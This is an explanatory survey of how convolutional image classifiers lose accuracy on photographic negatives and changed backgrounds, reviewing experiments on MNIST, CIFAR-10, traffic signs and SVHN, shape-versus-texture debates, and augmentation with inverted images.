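# Background Colour and Contrast Inversion in Convolutional Networks, and Whether the Failures Carry Over to Documents

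## What background colour and contrast inversion change in an image

Contrast inversion turns a picture into its photographic negative, making dark areas light and light areas dark. People can usually still name what a negative shows, but convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the image classifiers that dominated computer vision in the 2010s, often cannot. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained a CNN that labelled about 99% of handwritten test digits correctly, but only about 35% of the same digits in negative. Accuracy can also fall when only the background behind an object changes. Whether either effect carries over to documents matters in practice because text comes in many colour combinations, such as white on black or grey on blue.

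### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. Dividing by 255 gives a scale from 0 to 1, which is easier to work with. A colour picture has three such grids, one each for red, green and blue (RGB).

A CNN is a neural network that slides small learned filters over these grids. Each filter is a grid of numbers called weights. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath it and adds up the products. If a filter has negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right, for example, the sum is high where the image changes from dark to light, going left to right, and negative where it changes from light to dark. The sums from all positions form a new grid called a feature map. Most CNNs then apply ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive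 values and sets negative values to zero.

The next layer slides its own filters over the previous layer's feature maps, so it responds to combinations of simpler patterns. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, typically by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. LeNet-5, the small CNN that Hosseini and colleagues used for digits, has 6 filters in its first convolutional layer, 16 in the next and 120 in the last, all 5 × 5. Two fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every value from the layer before, reduce the result to ten scores, one per digit. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the highest number becomes the label.

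A training program starts with random weights, runs labelled images through the network and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the errors. Many programs also use augmentation, adding altered copies of the training images, such as shifted or mirrored ones, with the same labels. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that this kind of training can use any correlation between images and labels that also holds in the test set, even if it doesn't involve the object.

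### The usual datasets, and why test pictures resemble training pictures

Five collections of pictures come up again and again in this research.

- MNIST holds 60,000 training and 10,000 test pictures of handwritten digits, in greyscale and 28 × 28 pixels in size. The background is plain.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck. Krizhevsky, who built it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, took them from a much larger collection of web images, so the backgrounds are whatever happened to surround the object.
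- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, holds 51,840 images of 43 kinds of sign. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, cut them out of about ten hours of daytime driving video, and left a margin of roughly 10% around each sign. That strip of street, sky or foliage is all the background there is.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds digits from house numbers in Google Street View. JuliaHub's *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset*, a page of software documentation, lists 73,257 digits for training and 26,032 for testing, on quite diverse backgrounds.
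- ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and its best-known version has 1,000 classes. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, sorted 1,137 of its backgrounds and counted 558 nature scenes, 533 scenes connected with people and 46 that fitted neither group.

Researchers measure a network's accuracy on pictures kept out of training, but these nearly always come from the same source as the training pictures. The history of MNIST shows why. NIST, the US standards institute, intended the digits it had collected from Census Bureau employees for training and those from high-school students for testing, but the employees' digits were much cleaner and easier to recognise. LeCun, Cortes and Burges argued in *The MNIST Database* that a sound conclusion should not depend on which samples end up in which set. They therefore drew half of each set from the employees and half from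 the students, with no writer in both sets.

The other collections follow similar rules. CIFAR-10's test set contains 1,000 random images from each class. Stallkamp and colleagues also split their signs at random, but kept all images of one physical sign together, because near-identical frames in both the training and test sets would have made the test too easy.

A test of this kind gives a good estimate of how a network will do on more pictures of the same sort, but little information about how it will do on out-of-distribution images, which are of a kind that is rare in or absent from the training data. A photographic negative is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on ordinary photographs.

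### The negative image, worked through

Let X be an image whose values run from 0 to 1. Hosseini and colleagues define its negative as X* = 1 − X, at every pixel and in every colour channel. On the 0–255 scale the rule becomes 255 minus the old value, which is how the University of Edinburgh gives it in an online reference on image processing. Here is a patch of nine grey pixels, with its negative on the right:

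```
0.9  0.9  0.2        0.1  0.1  0.8
0.9  0.9  0.2        0.1  0.1  0.8
0.9  0.5  0.2        0.1  0.5  0.8
```

Inversion leaves middle grey (0.5) unchanged and moves every other value to the same distance on the opposite side of 0.5. Inverting a patch twice restores the original, so the operation loses no information.

The top row of the original has an edge between its second and third pixels, where the brightness drops by 0.7. In the negative, the edge is in the same place, but the brightness rises by 0.7. The same reversal happens between any two neighbouring pixels with brightness a and b, since (1 − b) − (1 − a) = −(b − a). Inversion therefore preserves every outline exactly but swaps its light and dark sides.

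Contrast polarity is whether a figure is darker or lighter than its background. Inverting the whole image reverses the polarity but leaves the shapes unchanged. Even simple software can depend on polarity. The University of Edinburgh reference gives the example of dilation, which expands the white areas of a two-tone image. Dilation enlarges a white object on a black background, but it shrinks the same object in the inverted image because the background is now the white area that expands.

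Inversion works on each colour channel separately. A strong red with the RGB values (204, 0, 0) becomes (51, 255, 255), a bright cyan. A German speed-limit sign, which has black numerals on white inside a red ring, becomes white numerals on black inside a cyan ring. The number is as legible as before, but the colours no longer match those of a real speed-limit sign. In a photograph of a solid object, the shading also reverses, so highlights become dark and shadows become bright.

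Hosseini and colleagues claim that inverting an image leaves its correct label unchanged in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, whose classes are clearly distinct. They add that this may not hold for ImageNet, which has many closely related classes. Two bird species that differ mainly in plumage, for example, would be hard to tell apart after inversion.

Papers differ on whether MNIST digits are dark on light or light on dark. The files store the background as 0 and the pen stroke as 255, and LeCun and colleagues describe these values as white and black, the reverse of the usual convention. *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (2021) accordingly presents the originals as black digits on white, while *Measure Estimation in the Barycentric Coding Model* (2022) reads 0 as black and 255 as white, which makes the digits light on dark. The network receives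 the same numbers in either case. Each digit fits into a box of 20 × 20 pixels inside the 28 × 28 image, so at least 384 of the 784 pixels are background, and inversion changes all of them from 0 to 255.

### Four manipulations that are easy to confuse

Inverting the whole image is one way to change the relation between a figure and its background. Experimenters can also invert only the figure or only the background, put a uniform colour behind the figure, or replace the background with a different scene. The table shows each of these changes applied to a dark grey figure (0.2) on a lighter grey background (0.6).

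| Manipulation | Figure | Background | Step from background to figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Invert the whole image | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Invert only the figure | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Invert only the background | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Replace the background with uniform white | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Replace the background scene | 0.2 | varies | varies |

Inverting the whole image preserves the size of every step in intensity, both inside the figure and along its outline. Inverting only the figure or only the background changes the contrast along the outline. As the table shows, this may or may not flip the edge's polarity, and it may weaken the edge. A pure black figure on a pure white background vanishes, because inverting either part makes both the same colour. Accuracy can therefore fall after partial inversion simply because the outline has become fainter or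 disappeared, which cannot explain a loss on full negatives.

Replacing the background with a uniform colour removes the surroundings and preserves every pixel of the object, including its colours and inner edges. Xiao and colleagues put ImageNet objects on black. Bersch and colleagues used black, white and 1/f noise, a cloudy random pattern that has no recognisable content, though it is not uniform. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, describes one version of an almond-sorting task with plain blue behind the almonds and another with blue painted over the almonds, to check whether the background alone could reveal the answer. The choice of colour also matters, since a black object loses its outline on a black background.

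Replacing the background scene also preserves the object's pixels, but it puts the object in another real scene. A scene can give a clue to the object's class, as water does for a fish, while plain blue rarely does. Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds taken from images of the same class, of a random class, or of the next class on their list. The same-class version is a control because it has the same cut-and-paste flaws as the others but keeps the clue. Bersch and colleagues varied the change gradually, using scenes from classes that range from closely related to very remote.

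"Background" on its own is ambiguous. Background colour here means the uniform colour or brightness behind an object or text, and background scene means the real surroundings of an object, such as grass or a street.

### Why text is a special case

Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts text in an image into characters. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text, so it can answer a question about a scanned invoice without necessarily transcribing it first.

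A page of text differs from a photograph in ways that matter for inversion. It often has only two main colours, the ink and the paper, with some intermediate greys where the edges of the letters blur. Most printed pages are dark on light. Letters are identified by shape, so an "R" is an "R" in any colour. Hosseini and colleagues observe that edges alone are enough to distinguish the digits in MNIST, whatever the pixel values of figure and background. Stallkamp and colleagues note that traffic signs, by contrast, were designed to be told apart by colour as well as by shape, icons and text.

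Line drawings of objects have much in common with text. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for testing networks on psychology experiments, draws them as white strokes on black by default. It cites a child who could readily identify line drawings despite never having seen any before.

The paper behind a letter also gives no clue to which letter it is, so plain documents offer no background scene to rely on. Digits in photographs are a mixed case. In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, the SVHN paper, Netzer, Wang and colleagues considered handwritten digits virtually solved for practical purposes and characters in photographs far more difficult. Finally, the negative of a page is much more ordinary than the negative of a photograph. Switching a text editor to a dark theme, for example, produces something close to a page negative.

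### Three explanations of the failures

Researchers and critics have explained the losses on negatives and changed backgrounds in three main ways.

- Networks learn surface statistics instead of objects: they rely on regularities of pixels, colours or frequencies that go with a label without defining the object, a tendency that *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017) set out to measure.
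- The training images were too narrow, and the same networks would cope with inversion and new backgrounds if their training data had varied enough in polarity, colour and setting.
- Inversion is an unfair test, because a negative also removes or reverses information that is a legitimate part of how objects look, so that failure on it does not show an inability to recognise objects.

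## The view that networks learn surface statistics instead of objects

Training and test pictures usually come from the same source, so they share incidental regularities, and a network that has learned only these can still score highly. High test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the objects, which is where the surface-statistics view starts.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the point with a toy task, telling stars from moons. At least three rules solve it: judge by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or judge by position, which happened to correlate with class in both the training and test pictures. People typically judge by shape, but a standard fully connected network learned the position rule. Because all three rules work on test pictures from the same source, finding out which one a network uses requires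 pictures that break these correlations, for example by varying size or position at random.

Jason Jo and Yoshua Bengio made the same case for photographs in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*. They wanted to explain why CNNs label unseen test images very well, yet often change their answer after a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels that a person barely notices. Photographs have strong statistical regularities, and earlier researchers had used such statistics to predict whether a scene contained particular objects. A network that relied on these regularities would do well on any test set that shared them, without needing an abstract concept of a frog or a ship, and would fail when a small change destroyed them.

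A test of this idea has to change an image's surface statistics while keeping the object recognisable. Hosseini and colleagues did this by reversing brightness, and Jo and Bengio did it by removing spatial frequencies.

### Accuracy on negatives

Hosseini and colleagues trained their networks only on ordinary images, then tested them on ordinary test images and their negatives. They used LeNet-5 for the digits. For CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, they built smaller versions of VGG, a CNN design that uses 3 × 3 filters throughout. These versions all end in two fully connected layers, and the number in each name is the number of layers with weights. MVGG-5 has three convolutional layers, with 16, 16 and 48 filters, and MVGG-9 has seven, with 16 to 64 filters.

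| Network | Images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on negatives | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 99.21% | 34.65% | about 10% |
| LeNet-5, trained with shifts and reflections | MNIST | 99.25% | 12.38% | about 10% |
| MVGG-5 | CIFAR-10 | 78.24% | 38.55% | 10% |
| MVGG-6 | CIFAR-10 | 80.86% | 41.66% | 10% |
| MVGG-7 | CIFAR-10 | 82.78% | 45.51% | 10% |
| MVGG-8 | CIFAR-10 | 83.17% | 46.16% | 10% |
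| MVGG-9 | CIFAR-10 | 84.01% | 47.88% | 10% |
| MVGG-8 | Traffic signs, colour | 98.54% | 12.66% | 3.76% |
| MVGG-8 | Traffic signs, greyscale | 98.12% | 12.29% | 3.76% |

The traffic-sign network lost the most accuracy, apart from the digit network trained with shifts and reflections, but ten people who sorted the same kinds of images lost only one or two percentage points. Unfamiliar colours explain little of the network's loss, because it did just as badly on greyscale signs, where inversion only swaps light and dark. Random guessing would score 3.76%, above one in 43, because some signs are much more common than others.

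LeNet-5 still recognised some negative images of digits, but it answered 4 and 6 disproportionately often. This is some of the best evidence for the surface-statistics view, because a network that recognised digits by their outlines, regardless of which side was darker, would have lost no accuracy.

From MVGG-5 to the deeper MVGG-9, accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points on negatives and 5.8 on ordinary images. Hosseini and colleagues took this as a sign that deeper networks capture the important features better, but the gap between the two kinds of image narrowed only from 39.7 to 36.1 points.

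To the researchers' surprise, adding shifted and reflected digits to the training set left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged but cut accuracy on negatives from 34.65% to 12.38%. Several repetitions gave similar results. They argued that such simple alterations fit the network even more closely to the kind of image it was trained on. Performance on negatives also got worse as training went on, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed high.

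Hosseini and colleagues suspected that the networks were memorising their training images. Neural networks have enough capacity to memorise a whole training set, and their predictions rarely change when an input moves slightly in a random direction. Most test images lie close to some training image, so a network could label them by association, but negatives lie much further away. However, the experiments did not measure memorisation, and association with nearby images alone would not obviously give 47.88% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 negatives, almost five times the rate of random guessing.

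The researchers also saw a security risk, and coined the term "semantic adversarial example" for a transformed image that a network misclassifies although people still see the same object in it. Such an image can differ in every pixel, whereas the change in an ordinary adversarial example must be too small to notice. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) applied the term to CIFAR-10 images with shifted colours, which cut a VGG16 network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. A network trained to withstand small pixel changes reached only 8.4%.

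### The first version and later repeats

Hosseini and Poovendran (2017) made a stronger claim in the paper's March 2017 version, *Deep Neural Networks Do Not Recognize Negative Images*. They wrote that accuracy on negatives fell "to the level of random classification" and concluded that networks trained on raw data cannot recognise the semantics of objects and possibly only memorise the inputs. By August, the title included the word "limitation", and the text described accuracy on negatives as significantly lower.

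The experiments had changed too. The first version used one small network for both digits and signs, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and two fully connected layers of 200 units. Its accuracy was 99.20% on ordinary digits and 6.68% on their negatives, and 95.63% on ordinary greyscale signs and 4.39% on their negatives. The negatives in this version came from the training images, so the network had already seen each digit and sign in its ordinary form.

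Even the 6.68% is too low to be called "random". Guessing among ten digits gives about 10%, and over tens of thousands of images, a score this far below that means the network's answers still depended on the image but were systematically wrong.

Hosseini and Poovendran also tried adversarial training, which adds deliberately perturbed images to the training set. With perturbations of up to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 per pixel, accuracy on negative digits stayed between 3.89% and 6.72%. At 0.5 it rose to 16.69%.

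Later in 2017, one person posted an informal rerun of the digit test online. He built the network as the first version described it and guessed the missing details, such as the training algorithm. A single run reached 99.10% on ordinary test digits and 47.64% on their negatives, about seven times the original figure (which he copied as 6.58%). His use of test images for the negatives is very unlikely to explain the difference, since networks of this kind do almost equally well on ordinary training and test digits. One informal run cannot establish a better figure, but it does show that the published description does not reliably lead to accuracy at or below chance. The result is still consistent with the weaker claim that networks lose much of their accuracy on negatives.

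The same run also tested a second reversal, which replaced each pixel value x with −x instead of 1 − x and reduced accuracy to 13.49%. The two versions differ by 1 at every pixel, so each edge has the same position, size and direction in both. Yet their accuracies differed by more than a factor of three. In that run, at least, the overall level of the pixel values had a large effect on accuracy, apart from any effect of which side of an edge was darker.

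More careful repeats gave results between the extremes. Babaiee and colleagues trained a standard CNN six times for *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*. It averaged 99.1% accuracy on ordinary digits and 29.0% on negatives, with a reported spread of ±10.1 points. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues averaged five runs of a small VGG-style network in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) and got 99.5% and 28.3%. Accuracy on negatives fell to 12.2% without batch normalisation, a step that keeps the mean and variance of each layer's inputs fixed within each small batch of training images.

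Small CNNs that label about 99% of ordinary digits correctly have scored from about 7% to 48% on negatives. This spread supports one part of the surface-statistics view, because it shows that ordinary test accuracy is a poor predictor of how a network will handle negatives. It also means that no single figure, including chance, describes how CNNs in general perform on negative digits.

### Removing spatial frequencies

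Jo and Bengio wanted a change that interfered less with human recognition than inversion, since people in earlier experiments had found negatives harder to recognise. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. In natural photographs the power of a wave falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so most of the power is in the low and middle frequencies. An experimenter can therefore delete many waves and leave the object recognisable.

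If F is the Fourier transform and M is a mask of ones and zeros, the filtered image is

```
X' = F⁻¹( M · F(X) )
```

where the dot means multiplication entry by entry. The experiment used two masks.

- The radial mask keeps every frequency within a distance r of the centre, where the lowest frequencies lie, and deletes the rest. The result is a slightly blurred image. With r = 11 on CIFAR-10, the mask keeps 377 of the 1,024 entries in each colour channel. With r = 4.25 on the SVHN house numbers, it keeps only 61.
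- The random mask deletes each frequency with a probability of 10%. Jo and Bengio drew one such mask for each dataset and applied it to all of its images, so that every image carried the same kind of distortion.

They left out MNIST because filtering made its digits hard to recognise. They used ResNets with 92 or 200 layers. ResNets are CNNs in which extra connections carry signals past groups of layers. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 84% for MVGG-9, so weak models could not explain the results.

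Each network was trained on one version of the images and then tested on all three. The table gives the 200-layer network's error rate on CIFAR-10, as a percentage. The gap is the difference between its highest and lowest error rates.

| Training images | Errors on ordinary images | Errors on radially filtered images | Errors on randomly filtered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% | 18.15 points |
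| Radially filtered | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% | 10.74 points |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% | 28.29 points |
| All three together | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% | 1.88 points |

The largest gap, 28 points, was for the network trained on randomly filtered images. With ordinary training, the gap was 20 points at 92 layers and 18 at 200. On SVHN, the gaps were about 6 points after ordinary training and 8 after training on randomly filtered images. More than doubling the number of layers made little difference on either dataset.

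The second row of the table shows that the blurred pictures still contained enough information for the task, since the network trained on them had an error rate of only 7.07% on them. This helps to rule out lost information as the reason the network trained on ordinary images failed on blurred ones. The network trained on blurred pictures also had an error rate of only 6.35% on ordinary images, hardly more than a network trained on those images. Ordinary training thus produced a dependence on fine detail that the task did not require, much as the surface-statistics view predicts.

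The experiment has weak points. Jo and Bengio judged by eye that the objects were still recognisable, but did not measure how well people could name them. They also started every network from the same random seed, so the tables do not show how much the gaps vary between runs.

Training on all three versions together closed the CIFAR-10 gap almost completely, but Jo and Bengio doubted that the network had now learned concepts. They thought it far more likely that it had gained a superficial robustness to the kinds of statistics in its training set. They compared this with adversarial training, which protects a network against the attacks used in training but not against attacks in general. They suggested that some other change to the images might open a new gap.

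That is a reasonable prediction, and the digit network that was trained with shifts and reflections but then failed on negatives fits it well. But Jo and Bengio did not test it on their own augmented networks. Without such a test, their argument is hard to refute, because a gap can be counted as evidence for surface learning and a closed gap as surface learning of a broader kind. For a fair test of the hypothesis, its supporters would have to say in advance how many new kinds of change a network must withstand before they accept that it has learned the object.

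Filtering and inversion also test different statistics. Because the Fourier transform is linear, F(1 − X) = F(1) − F(X), and F(1), the transform of a plain white image, is zero everywhere except at the lowest frequency, which represents average brightness. Every other frequency component keeps its strength and only changes sign, so a negative has the same balance of coarse and fine detail as its original. Jo and Bengio's masks disturb that balance, but reliance on it cannot explain the losses on negatives. Those must come from something that inversion does change, such as which side of an edge is darker or the level of brightness. "Surface statistics" therefore covers at least two separate weaknesses, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

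### From failing on an image to never having learned the object

The boldest version of the view is that networks never learned the object, because they fail to label both an image and its negative correctly. The reasoning is that a negative shows the same object as the original, so a network that had learned the object would get both right.

The second step is the weak one, because accuracy doesn't show which stage of a CNN failed. A CNN first computes features and then turns them into a label. It may have failed to separate the shapes at all, or it may have separated them and attached the wrong labels.

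Hosseini and colleagues (2018) trained three copies of one network, each of which scored 99.5% on ordinary digits. The first, trained only on ordinary digits, scored 28.3% on negatives. The second, also trained on correctly labelled negatives, scored 99.5% on them. The third was trained on ordinary digits and on negatives with their labels shifted up by one, so that a negative 3 was labelled 4 and a negative 9 was labelled 0. It scored 0% on negatives by their true labels, but 99.5% by the shifted ones.

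The third network answered "4" for nearly every unseen negative 3, so it must have been able to tell negative 3s from other negatives. It sorted negative digits almost perfectly, yet got every one wrong by the usual measure. On CIFAR-10, the same design gave 75.4% on ordinary images, 4.2% on negatives with true labels and 75.7% on negatives with shifted labels. The third network was trained on negatives, so its results don't show what happens inside a network that was not. They do prove that a network can recognise shapes well and still score very low.

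Evidence about networks with ordinary training comes from research on texture. Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the surface pattern of another, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. People tended to answer "knife", while CNNs trained on ImageNet tended to answer "elephant", which looks like surface learning. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a standard ResNet-50 went by shape in only 19.5% of the cases where it named either the shape or the texture correctly.

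But they also found that the later layers of such networks held more information about shape than the final answers reflected. Shape wasn't especially hard to learn, either. Hermann and colleagues trained new networks on large letters built out of small copies of another letter, some to name the large letter and others the small one. The networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Later *shortcut* research has also distinguished between what a network learns and what it uses. For example, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) cites work on retraining only the last layer as evidence that the learned features and the final classifier can play separate roles. None of these texture experiments used negatives, so they make a similar split between features and classifier plausible for inversion but don't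 prove it.

Researchers still disagree about how much CNNs depend on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected that mixed images show which cue wins when cues conflict, not which cue a network depends on. They removed one kind of information at a time from 800 ordinary photographs. When a filter smoothed away the texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the images into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shape, the network kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. These results suggest that the network relied mainly on small pieces of outline.

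Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, replied that shuffling may simply do more damage than smoothing. A drop in accuracy depends on both how much the network relied on a feature and how much information about the class the change destroyed. They estimated this loss of information by measuring how far apart the classes remained in a fixed set of handcrafted image features. They also replaced shuffling with a smooth distortion of the image. At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion, which again suggests that the networks relied on texture.

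The most direct form of the objection by Jiang and colleagues does not apply to the failures on negatives, because inversion loses no information. But the network that Burgert and colleagues describe is hard to classify as learning either surface statistics or objects. Fragments of outline are part of an object and help to define it, yet a network that matches them with a fixed light side and dark side would still fail when the two are swapped.

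Burgert and colleagues also tested the same ResNet-50 architecture with a modern training recipe. After the same shuffling, it kept 62% of its accuracy instead of 28%. A good part of the sensitivity to shuffling that had seemed inherent to convolutional networks therefore came from how people had trained them.

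## The view that the training images were too narrow

A second explanation is that the training images varied too little. A training program adjusts a network only in response to errors on the images it has. In MNIST every digit has the same contrast polarity, so training does not favour a network that recognises digits in both polarities over one that recognises them in only that polarity. If half the digits had the opposite polarity, the second network would get many of them wrong, and training would keep changing its weights. On this view, a network becomes invariant to a property (its answer stays the same when the property changes) only if that property varies within the classes it trains on.

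If this view is right, networks trained on more varied pictures should lose less accuracy on negatives. Adding negatives to the training set should also remove most of the loss, without any change to the architecture.

### Birds of many colours and uniform traffic signs

The same eight-layer network, MVGG-8, scored 46% on CIFAR-10 negatives but only about 13% on negatives of traffic signs, even though ordinary signs were much easier to classify. Hosseini and colleagues attributed this to the variety of the training images. The birds in CIFAR-10, for example, vary in colour, so a network that learns the class has to ignore colour to some extent. Images of one kind of traffic sign are very similar. They argued that the important factor is variety within each class, which colour pictures alone do not guarantee.

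The comparison is loose because the two datasets differ in more than variety. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the signs have 43, so a random guess is more likely to be right on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy on negatives was about 4.6 times chance for CIFAR-10 and 3.4 times chance for the signs, a much smaller difference than the one between the raw percentages. Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the test images the same and change only the training images.

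### Adding negatives to the training set

Hosseini and colleagues first tried training on negatives alone, using digits and traffic signs. They fine-tuned a network already trained on ordinary images by continuing its training with varying numbers of negatives. The more negatives they used, the better it did on negatives and the worse it did on ordinary images. They also trained new networks only on negatives. These learned to recognise negatives but did poorly on ordinary images.

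That second result is good evidence for the narrow-data view. A network trained only on negatives has the same kind of trouble with ordinary pictures as an ordinary network has with negatives, so the trouble comes at least partly from unfamiliarity. When there were few negatives to train on, fine-tuning an ordinary network also gave better results on negatives than training a new one, although the advantage shrank as the number of negatives grew. The network had therefore learned something from ordinary pictures that was useful for negatives too.

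The loss on ordinary images can be kept small. In their 2018 study of shape bias, Hosseini and colleagues trained a small VGG-style network on ordinary images and negatives together. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on negatives rose from 38.7% to 78.5%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 79.7% to 78.3%. On the digits, accuracy on ordinary images did not measurably fall.

The network may simply have learned a second set of pictures. To test this, the researchers trained it on all the ordinary images and the negatives of nine classes, then tested it on negatives of the tenth, and repeated this for every class. They also drew on notMNIST, a dataset of the letters A to J in many fonts, for more variety. The table shows how accuracy on negatives depended on the training images and on batch normalisation.

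| Training images | Batch normalisation | Accuracy on negative digits | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | No | 12.2% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary images only | Yes | 28.3% | 38.7% |
| Ordinary images, plus negatives of nine classes (tested on the tenth) | No | 0% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary images, plus negatives of nine classes (tested on the tenth) | Yes | 97.7% | 75.8% |
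| Ordinary images and negatives of all classes | Yes | 99.5% | 78.5% |
| Ordinary digits, plus letters in both polarities | Yes | 99.8% | not tested |
| Letters in both polarities first, then ordinary digits only | Yes | 95.4% | not tested |

With batch normalisation, a network could learn to recognise a negative 7 without ever having seen one, from negatives of the other nine digits or even of letters. This supports the idea that the network had acquired a general invariance to polarity, rather than just memorising extra pictures. In the last row, the invariance learned from letters survived a final training stage of a hundred passes through ordinary digits, with no negatives.

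On CIFAR-10, the network labelled negatives of the left-out class with 75.8% accuracy. Those negatives were made from training images, which the network had already seen in their ordinary form and labelled with 100% accuracy. The fair comparison is therefore with 100%, which leaves a gap of 24 points. Polarity invariance carried over to new classes almost completely for digits, but only partly for photographs.

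### How many negatives it takes

Training on a small number of negative images can lower accuracy on other negatives. Hosseini and colleagues trained a network on ordinary digits and on letters, with a separate label for each digit and each letter, and varied the number of negative letters. Including 10 to 100 negative letters lowered accuracy on negative digits from 28.3% to 0%, while including 10,000 raised it to 99%.

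A likely reason is that the few negatives introduced a new shortcut. Every negative in the training set was a letter, so a network could learn that an inverted picture is never a digit, and this rule would cause no errors in training. The same reasoning would explain the 0% for left-out digits without batch normalisation, where every negative belonged to one of the other nine classes. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but they did find that taking 10,000 negative digits from eight classes gave better results on the remaining classes than taking the same number from four.

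Two further checks show that the network has to see recognisable shapes in both polarities, with labels that treat the two versions as the same thing. When Hosseini and colleagues added pictures of random noise and their negatives to the training data, accuracy on negative digits stayed at about 30%. It also ended at about 30% when they trained the network first on letters whose negatives had the wrong labels, and then on ordinary digits.

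### Where varied data is not enough

One result in the same study suggests that the training data alone does not explain the failures. The study included a single-layer softmax classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values. After training on both ordinary and negative digits, this classifier labelled only about 15% of its training images correctly.

A short calculation shows why it had to fail. Let d(X) be the classifier's score for "3" minus its score for "8", so that a positive value favours 3. For some set of weights w and a constant b,

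```
d(X)     = w·X + b
d(1 − X) = (sum of w) − w·X + b = K − d(X),   where K = (sum of w) + 2b
```

The classifier gets a 3 right in both polarities only if d(X) and K − d(X) are both positive, which requires K to be positive. It gets an 8 right in both only if both values are negative, which requires K to be negative. Since K is the same for every image, a classifier that recognises even one 3 in both polarities must get every 8 wrong in at least one of them, however many negative images it trains on.

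Adding a hidden layer with ReLU removes this obstacle. Fully connected networks with one or two such layers learned to label digits well in both polarities. But when the researchers left out the negatives of one class, these networks scored 0% on that class, compared with 97.7% for the CNN. The training images were the same, so how far a network extends what it has learned about polarity depends on its design as well as its data. In these experiments, extending it to the left-out class required both convolution and batch normalisation. Common ways of limiting overfitting, L2 regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training), made no difference.

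### Augmentation policies that include inversion

People who train networks rarely add a full set of negatives. They usually apply random alterations to each image during training, and inversion is one of many possible alterations. In *AutoAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) used a search program to choose among 16 operations, including rotation, shearing, brightness changes and inversion.

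The program builds policies out of sub-policies. Each sub-policy consists of two operations in a fixed order, and each operation has a probability and, where relevant, a strength. One sub-policy for street numbers, for instance, shears the image vertically with a probability of 0.9 and then inverts it with a probability of 0.7. The search works in a loop:

1. A controller, itself a small neural network, proposes a policy of five sub-policies.
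2. A small image classifier trains with that policy, which picks one sub-policy at random for each image.
3. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images kept out of its training becomes the controller's reward, and the controller adjusts its next proposals.

After about 15,000 proposals per dataset, the researchers merged the five best policies into one with 25 sub-policies. Readers can calculate from the published policies how often each one inverts a training image. The policies also include solarising, which inverts only the pixels brighter than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a pale background of 0.9 becomes 0.1 while a dark stroke of 0.2 is unchanged, so the stroke ends up lighter than its background.

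| Images used for the search | Sub-policies that list inversion, out of 25 | Share of training images inverted | Share of training images solarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN street numbers | 12 | about 30% | about 9% |
| ImageNet | 3 | about 7% | about 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 (one with a probability of zero) | under 1% | about 8% |

Cubuk and colleagues say the share is high on street numbers because a number's particular colour matters less than its colour relative to the background. Inversion reverses that relation too, preserving only the size of the difference, but the number and therefore its label stay the same. *Learning Optimal Data Augmentation Policies via Bayesian Optimization for Image Classification Tasks* (2019) reports the same preference from a different search method, which used the results of earlier trials to decide which policy to try next. Its policies applied inversion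 with high probability on SVHN but hardly ever on CIFAR-10.

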